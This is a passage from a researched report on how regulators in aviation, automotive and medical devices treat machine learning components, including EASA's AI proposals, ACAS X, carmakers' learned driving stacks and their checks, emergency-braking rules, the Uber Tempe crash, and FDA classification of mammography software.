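In November 2025 EASA began to turn the concept papers into rules with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. According to EASA, the notice proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. In June 2026 EASA published for comment a proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper, which goes beyond the proposed rules (EASA, 2026).

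| | Issue 2 (March 2024) | NPA 2025-07 (November 2025) | Proposed Issue 3 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Guidance | Proposed detailed specifications | Draft guidance |
| AI levels | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 | Adds 3 |
| Techniques | Learning with or without labelled examples | Data-driven AI | Adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI |
| Criticality | Level C at most, or D without labels | An initial limit on criticality | Possible one-level reduction for a net safety benefit |
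| Run-time oversight | Detection of inputs outside the domain, with human oversight | Continuous monitoring in service | Remote supervision, or an independent oversight system |

In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator. EASA had already noticed that the high safety standards were pushing some applicants towards symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit facts and rules.

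The NPA does not allow a model to keep learning in operation. Developers must retrain it on the ground and introduce the new version as a controlled change. EASA told Halldale that this restriction and the limit on criticality were deliberate boundaries for innovation.

The NPA sets out a general framework, and a second proposal is meant to connect it to the existing rules for aircraft, air traffic control and other domains. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that EASA planned the second proposal for 2026. Ryan found that by 10 September 2026, about six months after comments on the NPA closed, EASA had published neither its responses nor the second proposal. Until the second proposal takes effect, an aircraft maker has to negotiate special conditions.

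Two ideas in proposed Issue 3 could change which roles are attractive. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the proposal's opening chapters, describes both, but the final conditions may differ. Under the first, an AI system that demonstrably makes operations safer overall could have its required assurance level reduced by one. The reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failures, and an EASA board would judge each case.

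This would help learned monitors in particular. Suppose a network warns of collisions the crew would otherwise miss, but a false warning could lead to a hazardous manoeuvre. The function would normally require level B, which is above the limit in Issue 2, but a one-level reduction would bring it down to C. Evidence that the network protects people would therefore reduce scrutiny, whereas European machinery law treats a protective purpose as a reason to increase it. The reduction is sensible when conventional technology offers no such warning, since refusing the network also leads to accidents. The risk is that the maker has to predict the benefit before the system has been used much, and may be wrong about how crews will react to it. The draft would let makers gather data in "shadow operations", in which the system runs in real conditions.

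The other idea is delegated oversight at Level 3, in which an independent system, rather than a person, would oversee the AI. This resembles doer/checker, and it would add technical monitors to a scale that has so far included only human overseers. A conventional monitor would be the obvious choice where someone can write down the safe limits, but a system that replaces an attentive pilot may need to interpret much of what happens during the flight.

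### Tools whose output somebody checks

AI can also affect an aircraft without being installed on it, for example by drafting code or examining parts for damage. In its paper for the Asia-Pacific authorities, EASA writes that tools "whose outputs are fully and independently verified may not require qualification", the process of showing that a tool is fit for its job. If people rely on the output without checking it, the tool needs qualification in proportion to the risk.

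The principle is older than modern AI, and DO-178C contains a version of it. If a language model writes part of a flight control program, and engineers then trace, review and test the code as though a colleague had written it, a mistake by the model is no worse than one by the colleague. The model therefore needs no qualification, and the developers can replace it with a newer one a month later.

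If the engineers write the code and the model's review replaces their own, nobody checks the model's verdict, so the model needs qualification. The rule therefore favours using a model to propose work that conventional methods check, just as the engineering standards favour a learned component that acts under a conventional monitor.

The preference changes when nobody checks the output of either tool. DO-178C then requires stricter qualification for a tool that could insert an error into the aircraft's software than for one that could only fail to detect an error. For level A software, an unchecked code generator needs the most demanding of five qualification levels, while a tool that only checks test results needs the least demanding. A learned reviewer therefore doesn't in itself require especially heavy qualification work. The large reduction in that work comes from independently checking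 whatever the model produces.

A model's usefulness depends largely on how much work it takes to verify its output "fully". If a network looks for cracks in X-ray images of aircraft parts, an inspector who examines only the flagged images checks its false alarms but not its misses. To verify the output fully, the inspector has to look at every image, so the network saves little time. Code is easier to verify because a computer can run thousands of tests quickly, but tests that engineers designed to catch human slips may not be as good at catching a model's mistakes.

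### The FAA and the joint industry standard

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in July 2024. The agency plans to work within the existing certification system, start with lower-risk uses and draw on industry standards. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing and needs a different kind of assurance. The FAA also warns against describing AI as though it were a person, because designers and operators remain responsible for it.

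The FAA's roadmap contains principles rather than a list of objectives like EASA's. A design with novel features can require special conditions under US rules too, so the applicant and the FAA negotiate much of the evidence.

A joint standard could make this more predictable. SAE International and EUROCAE, a European standards body for aviation equipment, are developing ARP6983/ED-324, a process for certifying aviation products that contain AI. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025), by researchers at the German Aerospace Center, gives 2026 as the expected date of the standard's first publication. If the authorities accept the standard as a means of compliance, it could do for trained models roughly what DO-178C does for code. The standard would not by itself remove EASA's limit on criticality.

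### ACAS X

Aviation has already accepted a safety system whose detailed behaviour no engineer wrote. ACAS X is a family of systems for avoiding mid-air collisions, designed to succeed TCAS II, whose rules engineers wrote by hand. For ACAS X, researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, working for the FAA, described the problem mathematically and had a computer calculate the best advice.

ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, is an adviser because it only advises pilots to climb or descend. ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, can also advise turns. If the aircraft carries out the advice automatically, ACAS Xu is a monitor that intervenes.

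The calculation gives every possible piece of advice a in every situation s an expected cost:

$$Q(s,a) = C(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\min_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Here s includes the relative positions and speeds of the two aircraft, C is the immediate penalty, and P is the probability that the next situation will be s′. The last part assumes that the system keeps choosing the advice with the lowest expected penalty. A collision carries a large penalty and an alert a small one, so the system stays silent unless the danger justifies an alert.

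Suppose, with invented numbers, that a collision carries a penalty of 10,000 points and an alert carries a penalty of one. If staying silent leaves a one-in-1,000 chance of a collision and climbing leaves one in 100,000, the expected penalty is 10 points for silence and 1.1 for climbing, so the system issues a climb alert. If silence leaves only a one-in-20,000 chance, its expected penalty is half a point, so the system stays silent. By choosing the penalties, the designers openly set the balance between missed dangers and unnecessary alerts.

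The computer solves the equation in advance for a grid of situations and stores the results in tables. In flight, ordinary code finds the nearest entries, interpolates between them and selects the advice with the best score.

This approach was compatible with certification for several reasons. The tables come from a written model and written costs, so another team can recalculate any entry. They are finite and do not change in use. They are also part of a published industry standard, RTCA's DO-385 of 2018 for ACAS Xa. An equipment maker has to show that its equipment reproduces the standard's behaviour, but doesn't have to justify the collision avoidance logic from scratch. It can develop the code that reads the tables under DO-178C.

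The developers separately tested whether the advice was good, using simulated encounters and flight tests. The quality of the tables depends on the assumptions about how pilots and other aircraft behave. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin and colleagues (2015) compared an early version of the system with conditions under which they had proved advice to be safe, and found situations where the two conflicted. Researchers could find such conflicts, and the developers could correct them, before aircraft carried the system.

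The tables are also large, and *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* describes storing them on certified avionics hardware as a challenge. An early version of ACAS Xu needed about two gigabytes. In *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and colleagues (2016) trained a neural network to imitate the table, which reduced the storage by a factor of about 1,000. A later version used 45 small networks, each with six hidden layers of 50 units. Together they contain about 600,000 numbers, or 2.4 megabytes at four bytes per number.

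The compression loses some information, so the networks sometimes give different advice from the table. Since engineers can check the network against every entry, the "Safety Net" design combines it with a conventional component that guarantees the table's answer at every grid point. One way to do this is to list the entries the network gets wrong and consult the list before using the network. If the network is wrong on 1% of entries, the list is a small fraction of the size of the original table.

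Two aircraft will usually be somewhere between grid points, and this check does not cover those cases. *Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) introduced a method for proving properties over whole ranges of inputs, for example that a network never reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close ahead and approaching. Katz and colleagues proved some properties of the ACAS Xu networks and found counterexamples to others. Each network has only five inputs, which makes such proofs much easier than for a network that processes camera images.

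ACAS Xu is an exception to the pattern that learned components are easier to verify in the actor than in the monitor. Its networks would be part of a monitor, yet they are among the easiest to verify because the lookup table they approximate serves as their specification.

### Pilots' objections

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants AI to support human decisions, not make them. In Halldale's article, it opposes giving AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical situations with the technology in its current state. It considers "black box" systems unsuitable when nobody can understand or track how they reach their outputs, and it sees no reason to accept less control or understanding just because a system is labeled "AI". It also worries that a system might stop answering at the edge of its domain, or make up an answer without telling the crew.

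Doubts about AI extend beyond pilots. About two-thirds of the aviation professionals in an EASA survey had reservations about it, according to Agence Europe's *EASA identifies several concerns among aviation professionals regarding introduction of AI*.

EASA replies that its framework requires explainability, monitoring and a way for people to intervene. The concept paper distinguishes what engineers and accident investigators need to know from what a pilot needs to know during a flight. An engineer may want to know which parts of an image influenced the network, while a pilot would find it more useful to be told that the camera can no longer see the runway reliably.

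Explanations of this kind help when there is time to use them. Pilots are expected to respond to a collision warning within about five seconds, so they cannot study the reasons first. They also cannot reconstruct the calculation behind an ACAS X table. They can reasonably follow the advice because other people checked the system beforehand. For fast decisions, the quality of that checking matters more than an explanation in the cockpit, and a convincing explanation of a wrong answer could do harm.

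The association's objection to shared authority is harder to answer. At Level 2B the AI can take some decisions by itself, but EASA still holds the pilot accountable for the operation, including those decisions. EASA responds that the pilot can always intervene, but that only helps if the pilot notices the AI's mistake in time.

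## Road vehicles: checks on learned driving and learned checks on drivers

Carmakers face two kinds of safety rules, which favour machine learning in opposite roles. Engineering standards make it easier to let a neural network drive if a simpler component checks its actions. Other rules require the car to brake for pedestrians or warn a driver who is falling asleep. These rules set tests for whether the protection works but few requirements for how the maker builds it, so a neural network may be the cheapest way to comply.

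### Three standards for a missed pedestrian

Suppose a car fails to brake for someone in a wheelchair. ISO 26262 covers the case if something malfunctioned, such as a damaged chip that corrupted the network's calculations. ISO 21448 covers it if every part worked as built but the network did not recognise the wheelchair. ISO/PAS 8800 addresses why a network might have such a gap, for example because its training images included no wheelchairs.

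ISO 21448 covers the "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns dangers from weaknesses in a system that has no fault. Engineers look for triggering conditions that expose these weaknesses, such as low sun or an oddly shaped trailer. They then improve the system, or restrict where it may operate, until the known dangerous situations are rare enough. They also have to search for unknown dangerous situations, by driving and simulating until the remaining risk appears to be below a limit that the maker has set and justified. The search is long, and *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues, 2019) cites a catalogue of 1,470 separate hazards for computer vision alone. The first version of ISO 21448 covered only driver assistance at Levels 1 and 2, but the 2022 edition also covers higher levels.

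Neither ISO 21448 nor ISO/PAS 8800 replaces the ASIL, which ISO 26262 derives from three ratings. Severity runs up to 3, exposure to the situation up to 4, and controllability up to 3, where 3 means people can hardly prevent the harm. If none of the ratings is zero, the standard's table is equivalent to adding them. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower gets QM, ordinary quality management.

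Controllability gives makers a reason to keep a human driver. If a lane-keeping network might steer into oncoming traffic, the severity is 3, and the exposure is 4 because the car meets oncoming traffic on most trips. If the system can only nudge the wheel, and nearly every driver can easily resist it, controllability is 1 and the total gives ASIL B. If nobody is holding the wheel or watching the road, controllability is 3 and the same error by the same network gets ASIL D, which is two levels higher.

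The maker of a network that needs ASIL D can't achieve it by following a list of methods. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, explains what a network's safety argument should cover, including data, requirements and behaviour in use, but the maker still has to persuade an assessor that the argument is strong enough. Radlak and colleagues wanted to fit learned components into the existing documents of ISO 26262, which allows developers to omit a required document if they can justify the omission. Their example was a lane-detection network. They excluded end-to-end driving, in which a network turns raw sensor data directly into steering. Several companies now want to sell roughly this kind of system. The maker's other option is ASIL decomposition, which puts most of the safety burden on an independent check.

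### What is learned in the checking layer

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, describes its driving model in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). Two parts of the model interpret the scene. One combines camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions. The other, a vision-language model trained with Google's Gemini, handles unusual scenes. For example, if a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lane beside it is clear, this model can prompt the car to turn around. A third part, the decoder, predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories for the car. A separate "onboard validation layer" then verifies the trajectories.

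Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the validation layer as a "separate, AI-based safety system". The layer checks every trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, using techniques that include reinforcement learning. Waymo has not published which of these checks are learned, or what happens after the layer rejects a trajectory.

The check's independence is also limited, because it appears to get at least some of its information from the model it is checking and may share that model's blind spots. According to Waymo, the decoder also produces signals for validating trajectories, and the model generates explicit lists of objects and road features partly to make validation possible. Waymo's published account supports the claim that the check judges the trajectory separately, but doesn't establish that it perceives the road separately.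 Waymo also reports a more than tenfold reduction in crashes with serious injuries compared with human drivers, but this figure is for the whole car, so it doesn't measure the check's contribution.

Nvidia puts more emphasis on conventional software. Kani, in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, describes a "dual-stack" design in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, with an end-to-end learned driver and a parallel "classical safety stack". AEE Mobility's *NVIDIA Unveils Halos OS as a Security Platform for Robotaxis* reports that the company's newer robotaxi platform uses rule-based functions to monitor the AI models and keep them within defined limits. According to Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles*, the full system also contains a "policy and safety evaluator". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said when presenting it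 in January 2026 that it lets the learned driver act when it is confident and otherwise returns control to the classical stack. This resembles Simplex, except that Simplex bases the switch on whether the fallback could still keep the car safe rather than on confidence, which can be high even when a network is wrong.

In driving software, "classical" usually means having separate modules for perception, planning and control. The perception modules are often neural networks, so a classical stack may still use machine learning. It is unclear from Nvidia's accounts how much of the safety stack is learned. The certificates Kani lists don't help much either. One covers cybersecurity processes, and the ASIL D claim is for the operating system, which can run a program reliably without improving the program's decisions.

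Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driving systems, has published the clearest conventional rule. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, its researchers, set it out in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) and called it Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. When one car follows another, it must keep at least this distance:

$$d_{\min} = \left[v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\right]_+$$

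Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the rear car might accelerate at a rate a during that time and then brake at only b_r, while the front car brakes as hard as b_f. The plus sign means a negative result counts as zero. If both cars are travelling at 14 metres per second, ρ is 0.5 seconds, and a, b_r and b_f are 3, 5 and 8 metres per second squared, the gap has to be at least about 19 metres.

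An engineer can completely verify code for this formula. But the code needs the other car's position and speed, which Mobileye's systems estimate with neural networks. To guard against errors in those estimates, the company is developing one perception system that uses only cameras and another that uses radar and lidar, so that the two make different mistakes.

In 2024 Mobileye described another arrangement, with a primary system, a guardian and a fallback, all of which could be neural networks. The guardian judges the primary system's plan, and if the guardian rejects it, the car follows the fallback's plan. A bad outcome generally needs two errors at once, and there are three pairs of components. If each component gets one situation in 10,000 wrong, independently of the others, the probability of a bad outcome is about 3 × (10⁻⁴)², or three in 100 million. However, if low sun makes two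 of them fail together in one situation in a million, this shared failure alone is more than 30 times as likely as the calculated total.

Some companies are less interested in explicit checks. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing end-to-end networks. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at its scale. His testimony is useful because Waymo says it has tried such systems, but Axios also points out that the standards Waymo recommends would favour Waymo, which has a head start.

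### Approval before sale and approval by the maker

In Europe, Japan and many other places, an authority must approve a type of car before the maker can sell it. The maker submits documents and test vehicles, and a technical service examines them. In the United States, the maker certifies that its cars meet the federal standards. NHTSA can later buy a car, test it and order a recall.

Type approval therefore lets someone outside the company ask about a neural network before it reaches the road. Some UN regulations include an assessment of complex electronic systems, in which the maker must explain its safety concept and how the system responds to faults. Kani mentions that Nvidia's driving software completed such an assessment. Under US self-certification, a maker may never have to explain its network to NHTSA if the car passes the tests and shows no defect. The maker is still legally responsible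 afterwards, so it has a reason to collect the same evidence, but it decides for itself how much is enough.

The international rules differ in the same way. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that countries under a 1958 agreement recognise each other's approvals. A separate 1998 agreement, which includes the United States and China, produces global technical regulations (GTRs) that take effect in a country only once it puts them into its own law.

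| UN rule | What it covers | The human's job | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation 157 | Automated lane keeping, mainly on motorways | Take over when the car asks | In force since 2021 |
| Regulation 171 | Assistance that controls steering and speed together | Supervise throughout | In force since 2024 |
| Regulation 185 | Automated driving at Level 3 and above | Take over on request, or nothing | UN forum approved it in June 2026 |
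| GTR 26 | Automated driving under the 1998 agreement | Same as Regulation 185 | Each country decides how to apply it |

Regulation 157 shows how a rule can demand safe behaviour without mentioning machine learning. Suppose another vehicle cuts in ahead. The automated car has to avoid hitting it if the time to collision, as the vehicle enters the lane, is longer than

$$\frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2 \times 6} + 0.35 \text{ seconds}$$

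where v_rel is the closing speed in metres per second. The first term is the time margin needed to brake at 6 metres per second squared, and the other 0.35 seconds allow for the system's reaction. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the limit is about 1.2 seconds, or 12 metres. A cut-in closer than this may be unavoidable. The formula is equally suitable for testing a conventional planner and a neural one.

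Regulation 185 relies less on formulas. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a record of the negotiations, reports that the drafters chose to rely more on the maker's safety management system, safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests. The car must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to Inside Global Tech. UNECE adopted the regulation on 24 June (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Under United Nations (2026) rules, it will apply from the date in its text to every party to the 1958 agreement that has not objected or opted out.

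A safety case suits a learned driver better than the tables in ISO 26262 because the maker can choose what evidence to present. It also leaves a lot to the authority's judgement. An experienced authority might ask whether the checking layer uses the same perception system as the learned driver, while a less experienced one might accept a diagram that shows the two as separate.

### Whether UN rules distinguish learned parts

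None of these regulations has a separate approval procedure for learned components, but in October 2026 Japan proposed a way to consider end-to-end systems under Regulation 185 and GTR 26, according to summaries published by GlobalAutoRegs. Japan said a single model may respond flexibly to traffic and depend less on detailed maps, but investigators may be unable to reproduce its behaviour or find the cause of a crash. It suggested identifying the issues first, then discussing whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements.

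The Netherlands made a different proposal in the same month. Makers would have an AI management system covering data, model development, testing and changes, alongside their existing systems for safety, cybersecurity and software updates. Authorities would not need special product tests for AI or a new approval for every model update. This would be convenient for makers that retrain often, but it would make the quality of the audit more important, since a well-run company can still release a worse model. Neither proposal would by itself favour a learned driver over a learned monitor.

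The United Kingdom and its approval agency raised the possibility of approving a driving system separately from the car. A supplier could then complete the main assessment once and sell the system to several carmakers, much like the makers of learned safety components for machinery. The UK paper also warns that suppliers may withhold information and that legal responsibility may be unclear. Both problems could get worse if different suppliers made the actor and the monitor, because someone would have to show that the two do not fail together.

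The regulations also create a need for machine learning systems that monitor drivers. Regulation 157 requires a Level 3 system to check whether the driver can take over, using signs such as eye movements or use of the controls. In October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed stricter conditions for Regulation 185. The automated system would keep safe control until the handover was complete, and would bring the car to a safer condition if the driver was not suitably engaged in time. To meet such a rule, the system would have to detect where the driver is looking, which normally requires a camera and a neural network.

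Manufacturers can use simple measures for some of the monitoring they must do after approval. The European Commission tested several on a US dataset of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, which means it ranks a random crash as riskier than a random stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. Time to collision scored 0.832. This is accurate enough to help find events to investigate, but far from accurate enough to trigger emergency braking.

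The United States has taken part in this work but has not committed to the result. NHTSA explains in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) that countries under the 1998 agreement are expected to start the process of adopting a new GTR, and to give notice if they decide they cannot adopt it. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance and is accepting public comments until July 2027. The planned chapters include safety cases and remote assistance.

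The EU's AI Act adds little to carmakers' direct obligations for now, even though a neural network for emergency braking counts as a safety component. ERTICO, a European transport partnership, lists vehicle safety components among the products whose high-risk duties start in August 2028. But cars, like machinery, come under Section B of the Act's Annex I, so those duties will reach them only through future type-approval rules.

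### The US emergency braking standard

Emergency braking is the clearest example of a regulator requiring a protective function without choosing the technology. In the United States, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127) sets these main conditions for new cars and light trucks.

| What the car must do | Condition |
|---|---|
| Avoid a vehicle ahead | Up to 50 mph without help from the driver, and up to 62 mph if the driver brakes too gently |
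| Apply the brakes before an imminent collision with a vehicle | Up to 90 mph |
| Apply the brakes for a pedestrian | Up to 45 mph, with tests in daylight and darkness |
| Avoid needless braking | Over a steel plate and between two parked cars at 50 mph, adding no more than 0.25 g of deceleration |

It is hard to pass all the tests without recognising objects, though the standard does not require a neural network or even a camera. Radar measures distance and speed well, but a steel plate in the road can reflect a stronger signal than a pedestrian does. A car with radar sensitive enough to detect every pedestrian may therefore brake for plates too. Neural networks trained on camera images help tell the two apart, so many carmakers combine cameras with radar. A conventional program can still confirm that an object is in the car's path and calculate when to brake.

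At 50 mph, or about 22 metres per second, a car that slows by 9 metres per second squared needs 28 metres to stop. If the brakes take 0.3 seconds to build up pressure, it travels nearly 7 metres more. The system therefore has to act when the obstacle is about 35 metres away, little more than a second and a half before impact. An attentive driver who is about to change lanes may see this as a false intervention. Waiting until the driver can no longer steer around the obstacle would avoid that complaint, but then the brakes could not prevent the collision.

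The two false-braking track tests catch obvious mistakes, such as braking for a steel plate, but they can't show that false braking is rare. A car could pass both and still brake for a shadow on a motorway once a year.

Under ISO 26262, a hazard analysis can give a failure to brake a low ASIL, because the driver is still supposed to brake. Unwanted braking can get a higher ASIL, because if the car brakes hard on a clear motorway, the driver behind may have no time to react. The maker then has a strong reason to add conventional conditions outside the network that must all hold before the car brakes hard. These conditions reduce false braking but can also block a correct detection. FMVSS 127 gives the maker a reason to loosen them, because a blocked detection means a failed crash test.

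Carmakers objected to the balance the regulator chose. Harris and colleagues recount that NHTSA clarified parts of the rule in November 2024 but kept its main requirements, and that the president of the Alliance for Automotive Innovation then called the decision disastrous and predicted it would frustrate drivers. The alliance went to court in January 2025, and the case has been on hold since that February.

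On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the automatic emergency braking deadline for major carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031. Small-volume makers would have until September 2032. The headline of its announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, is premature, since the 2029 date remains in force until NHTSA finishes the rule. Preliminary tests of 2025 models found that current systems struggle to avoid contact consistently at high speed and in low light. The agency is also asking for data on false braking and the risks of unexpected stops.

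The delay weakens the idea that a demanding target will produce the technology on schedule, though it doesn't show that the target is impossible. Safety groups disagree with the extension. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called it unnecessary, according to Perez (2026) in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*. The group found it especially puzzling that the government was also speeding up the deployment of automated vehicles, which need automatic braking to avoid crashes.

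### Europe's warnings for tired and distracted drivers

The EU's General Safety Regulation of 2019 requires cars to have systems that monitor drivers for drowsiness and distraction. These systems only warn the driver. Drowsiness warnings became compulsory for new vehicle types in July 2022 and for all new cars in July 2024. Distraction warnings followed for new types in July 2024 and for all new cars in July 2026.

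The drowsiness system has to work above 70 km/h. Its target is a driver at level 8 on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, a nine-point scale on which level 8 means sleepy and making some effort to stay awake. In the maker's validation study, the system needs an average sensitivity above 40%, where

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\text{correct warnings}}{\text{correct warnings} + \text{missed cases}}$$

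A system that misses more than half of these cases can therefore be legal. The warning adds to what the driver notices unaided, sleepiness is difficult to measure, and the test relies on people's uncertain ratings of their own sleepiness. These are reasons to accept a standard that seems very lenient compared with the miss probabilities in a safety case.

Carmakers can meet the drowsiness rule without a camera. A tired driver may drift and then correct sharply, and a conventional formula or a learned model can look for this pattern in the steering and the car's position in its lane. But when lane-keeping assistance does most of the steering, the driver makes few corrections, and a camera that tracks eyelids becomes more useful.

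In practice, the distraction rule leaves less choice about whether to use machine learning. Above 50 km/h, the system has to warn a driver whose gaze stays too low, for example on a phone in their lap, for 3.5 seconds. Between 20 and 50 km/h, the limit is 6 seconds. The timer is easy to program, but nobody can write a complete specification for estimating gaze from a camera image, because glasses, make-up, darkness and different faces all change the image. The obvious design is a neural network that estimates gaze and a conventional timer that triggers the warning.

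The time limits also reduce needless warnings, since a one-second glance at the speedometer doesn't trigger one. But a car at 100 km/h travels 97 metres in 3.5 seconds, so the driver may hit something before the warning sounds. A shorter limit would catch more dangerous glances but also annoy more drivers who are paying attention. Manufacturers must keep false warnings down, but the main pass criteria cover the warnings a system must give and set no maximum rate of false ones. Drivers can switch off the distraction warning until they next start the car.

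Learned monitors face lighter requirements under these rules than under the machinery rules in the previous sections. A gaze detector's role in protecting people does not oblige its maker to bring in a notified body, and the maker does not have to prove that the detector misses at most one in 10,000 distracted drivers. This is reasonable for a warning that can only help a human driver. It becomes less reasonable if the maker uses the same detector to decide whether a driver may look away from the road, because the car's safety then depends on the detector's output.

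### The one-second delay in Tempe

A maker can also meet the demand for fewer false interventions by deliberately delaying a protective function. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across the road. The car was driving itself, with a human operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes precisely what the software did in the last few seconds before the crash.

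The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier movement, so it repeatedly failed to predict that she would cross into the car's lane. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before emergency braking, a feature called action suppression, because the engineers were concerned that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During that second, the software was supposed to verify the danger or the operator was supposed to take over, but the operator had been looking at a phone.

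After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. By then it could not, so 0.2 seconds before impact the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The delay probably made the impact much faster. The car was travelling at about 43 mph, or 19 metres per second, and was roughly 22 metres from her when the software recognised the emergency. Stopping from that speed takes about 26 metres when braking at 7 metres per second squared, so the car was already too close to stop. But immediate full braking would have cut the impact speed to about 17 mph, or about 24 mph if the brakes took 0.2 seconds to respond. These are idealised calculations, but even the slower response would have removed well over half of the car's kinetic energy before impact.

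Action suppression was ordinary code that worked as its designers specified. It reduced false interventions by giving part of the monitor's job to a person, so the design could be safe only if that person was ready every time. In the harm-rate formula, Uber reduced f by accepting a higher q, then relied on the operator to lower q again.

Uber's modified Volvo also had its manufacturer's emergency braking system. Uber disabled it while the automated system was driving because the two systems' radars and brake commands might interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its system switched on. The car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of them and slowed to less than 10 mph before impact in the other three. These results suggest that a simpler system already in the car might have prevented the death, although Volvo ran the simulations itself and the pedestrian's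 movements varied between runs, so they do not establish exactly what would have happened that night. After the crash, Uber removed the one-second delay and changed its radar so that Volvo's braking could stay on while the automated system drove.

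## Medical devices: how the clinician's role sets the burden

Medical device law often relies on a clinician to catch what software misses, as Uber relied on a person. The evidence a maker needs depends on what is left for the clinician to do. Whether engineers wrote or trained the software usually matters less than its intended use, the purpose the maker states in labels, instructions and advertising.

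The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts devices into three classes. Class I devices must meet only general controls, such as rules on registration and labelling. Class II devices usually must also meet special controls, which are requirements for one type of device, such as a particular test. Class III devices normally need premarket approval, the most demanding route.

A new type of device starts in Class III, however harmless it is. The Federal Register's *Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging Software* (2026) explains that this applies by law to any device not on the market before 28 May 1976. To avoid premarket approval, the maker must show that the device is equivalent to an existing one or persuade FDA to create a new type in a lower class.

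### One model with four claims

A company that trains a neural network to find signs of breast cancer in mammograms could sell the same frozen network with four different claims.

The company could claim that the software moves suspicious mammograms to the top of the radiologist's worklist, which FDA calls triage. Under US federal regulations (eCFR), triage software doesn't point to a place in the image or remove any case from the queue. The maker has to test the software's own accuracy and show that it triages effectively, for example that clinicians get to the prioritised images sooner.

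If the software marks suspicious areas instead, the maker has to show that radiologists perform better with the marks than without them. This may require a reader study, in which radiologists read the same images with and without the software and researchers compare their answers with the known diagnoses.

Software that supports a diagnosis assesses how suspicious a lesion looks. The FDA has one device type for software that assesses lesions someone has already found and another for software that also finds the lesions. The FDA requires tests of both types, with the software alone and with clinicians using it.

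Finally, the company could claim that the software reports clearly normal mammograms by itself. None of the US device types above covers this, so the device would start in Class III. Evidence that radiologists perform better with the software would no longer be relevant, because no radiologist would look at these images. The company would have to show how often the software clears a woman who has cancer. If 600 of 100,000 women screened have cancer and the software wrongly clears 1% of them, six women go home with an undetected cancer. Radiologists would have missed some of those cancers too, so the fair comparison is with how many they would have found.

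| Claim for the mammogram network | US class | US route | Main evidence | Likely European class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder the worklist | II | 510(k) | Accuracy of the software, and faster review of prioritised images | IIa or IIb |
| Mark suspicious areas | II | 510(k) | Better performance by radiologists | IIb |
| Support a diagnosis | II | 510(k) | Accuracy of the software, and better performance by radiologists | IIb |
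| Clear normal mammograms without a radiologist | III by default | Premarket approval, or De Novo to reach a lower class | Accuracy of the software in real conditions | IIb |

Rule 11 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) sets the European classes. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in Class IIa. It moves up to Class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery, and to Class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Software that monitors vital signs is in Class IIb if a change in them could mean immediate danger. Most other software is in Class I.

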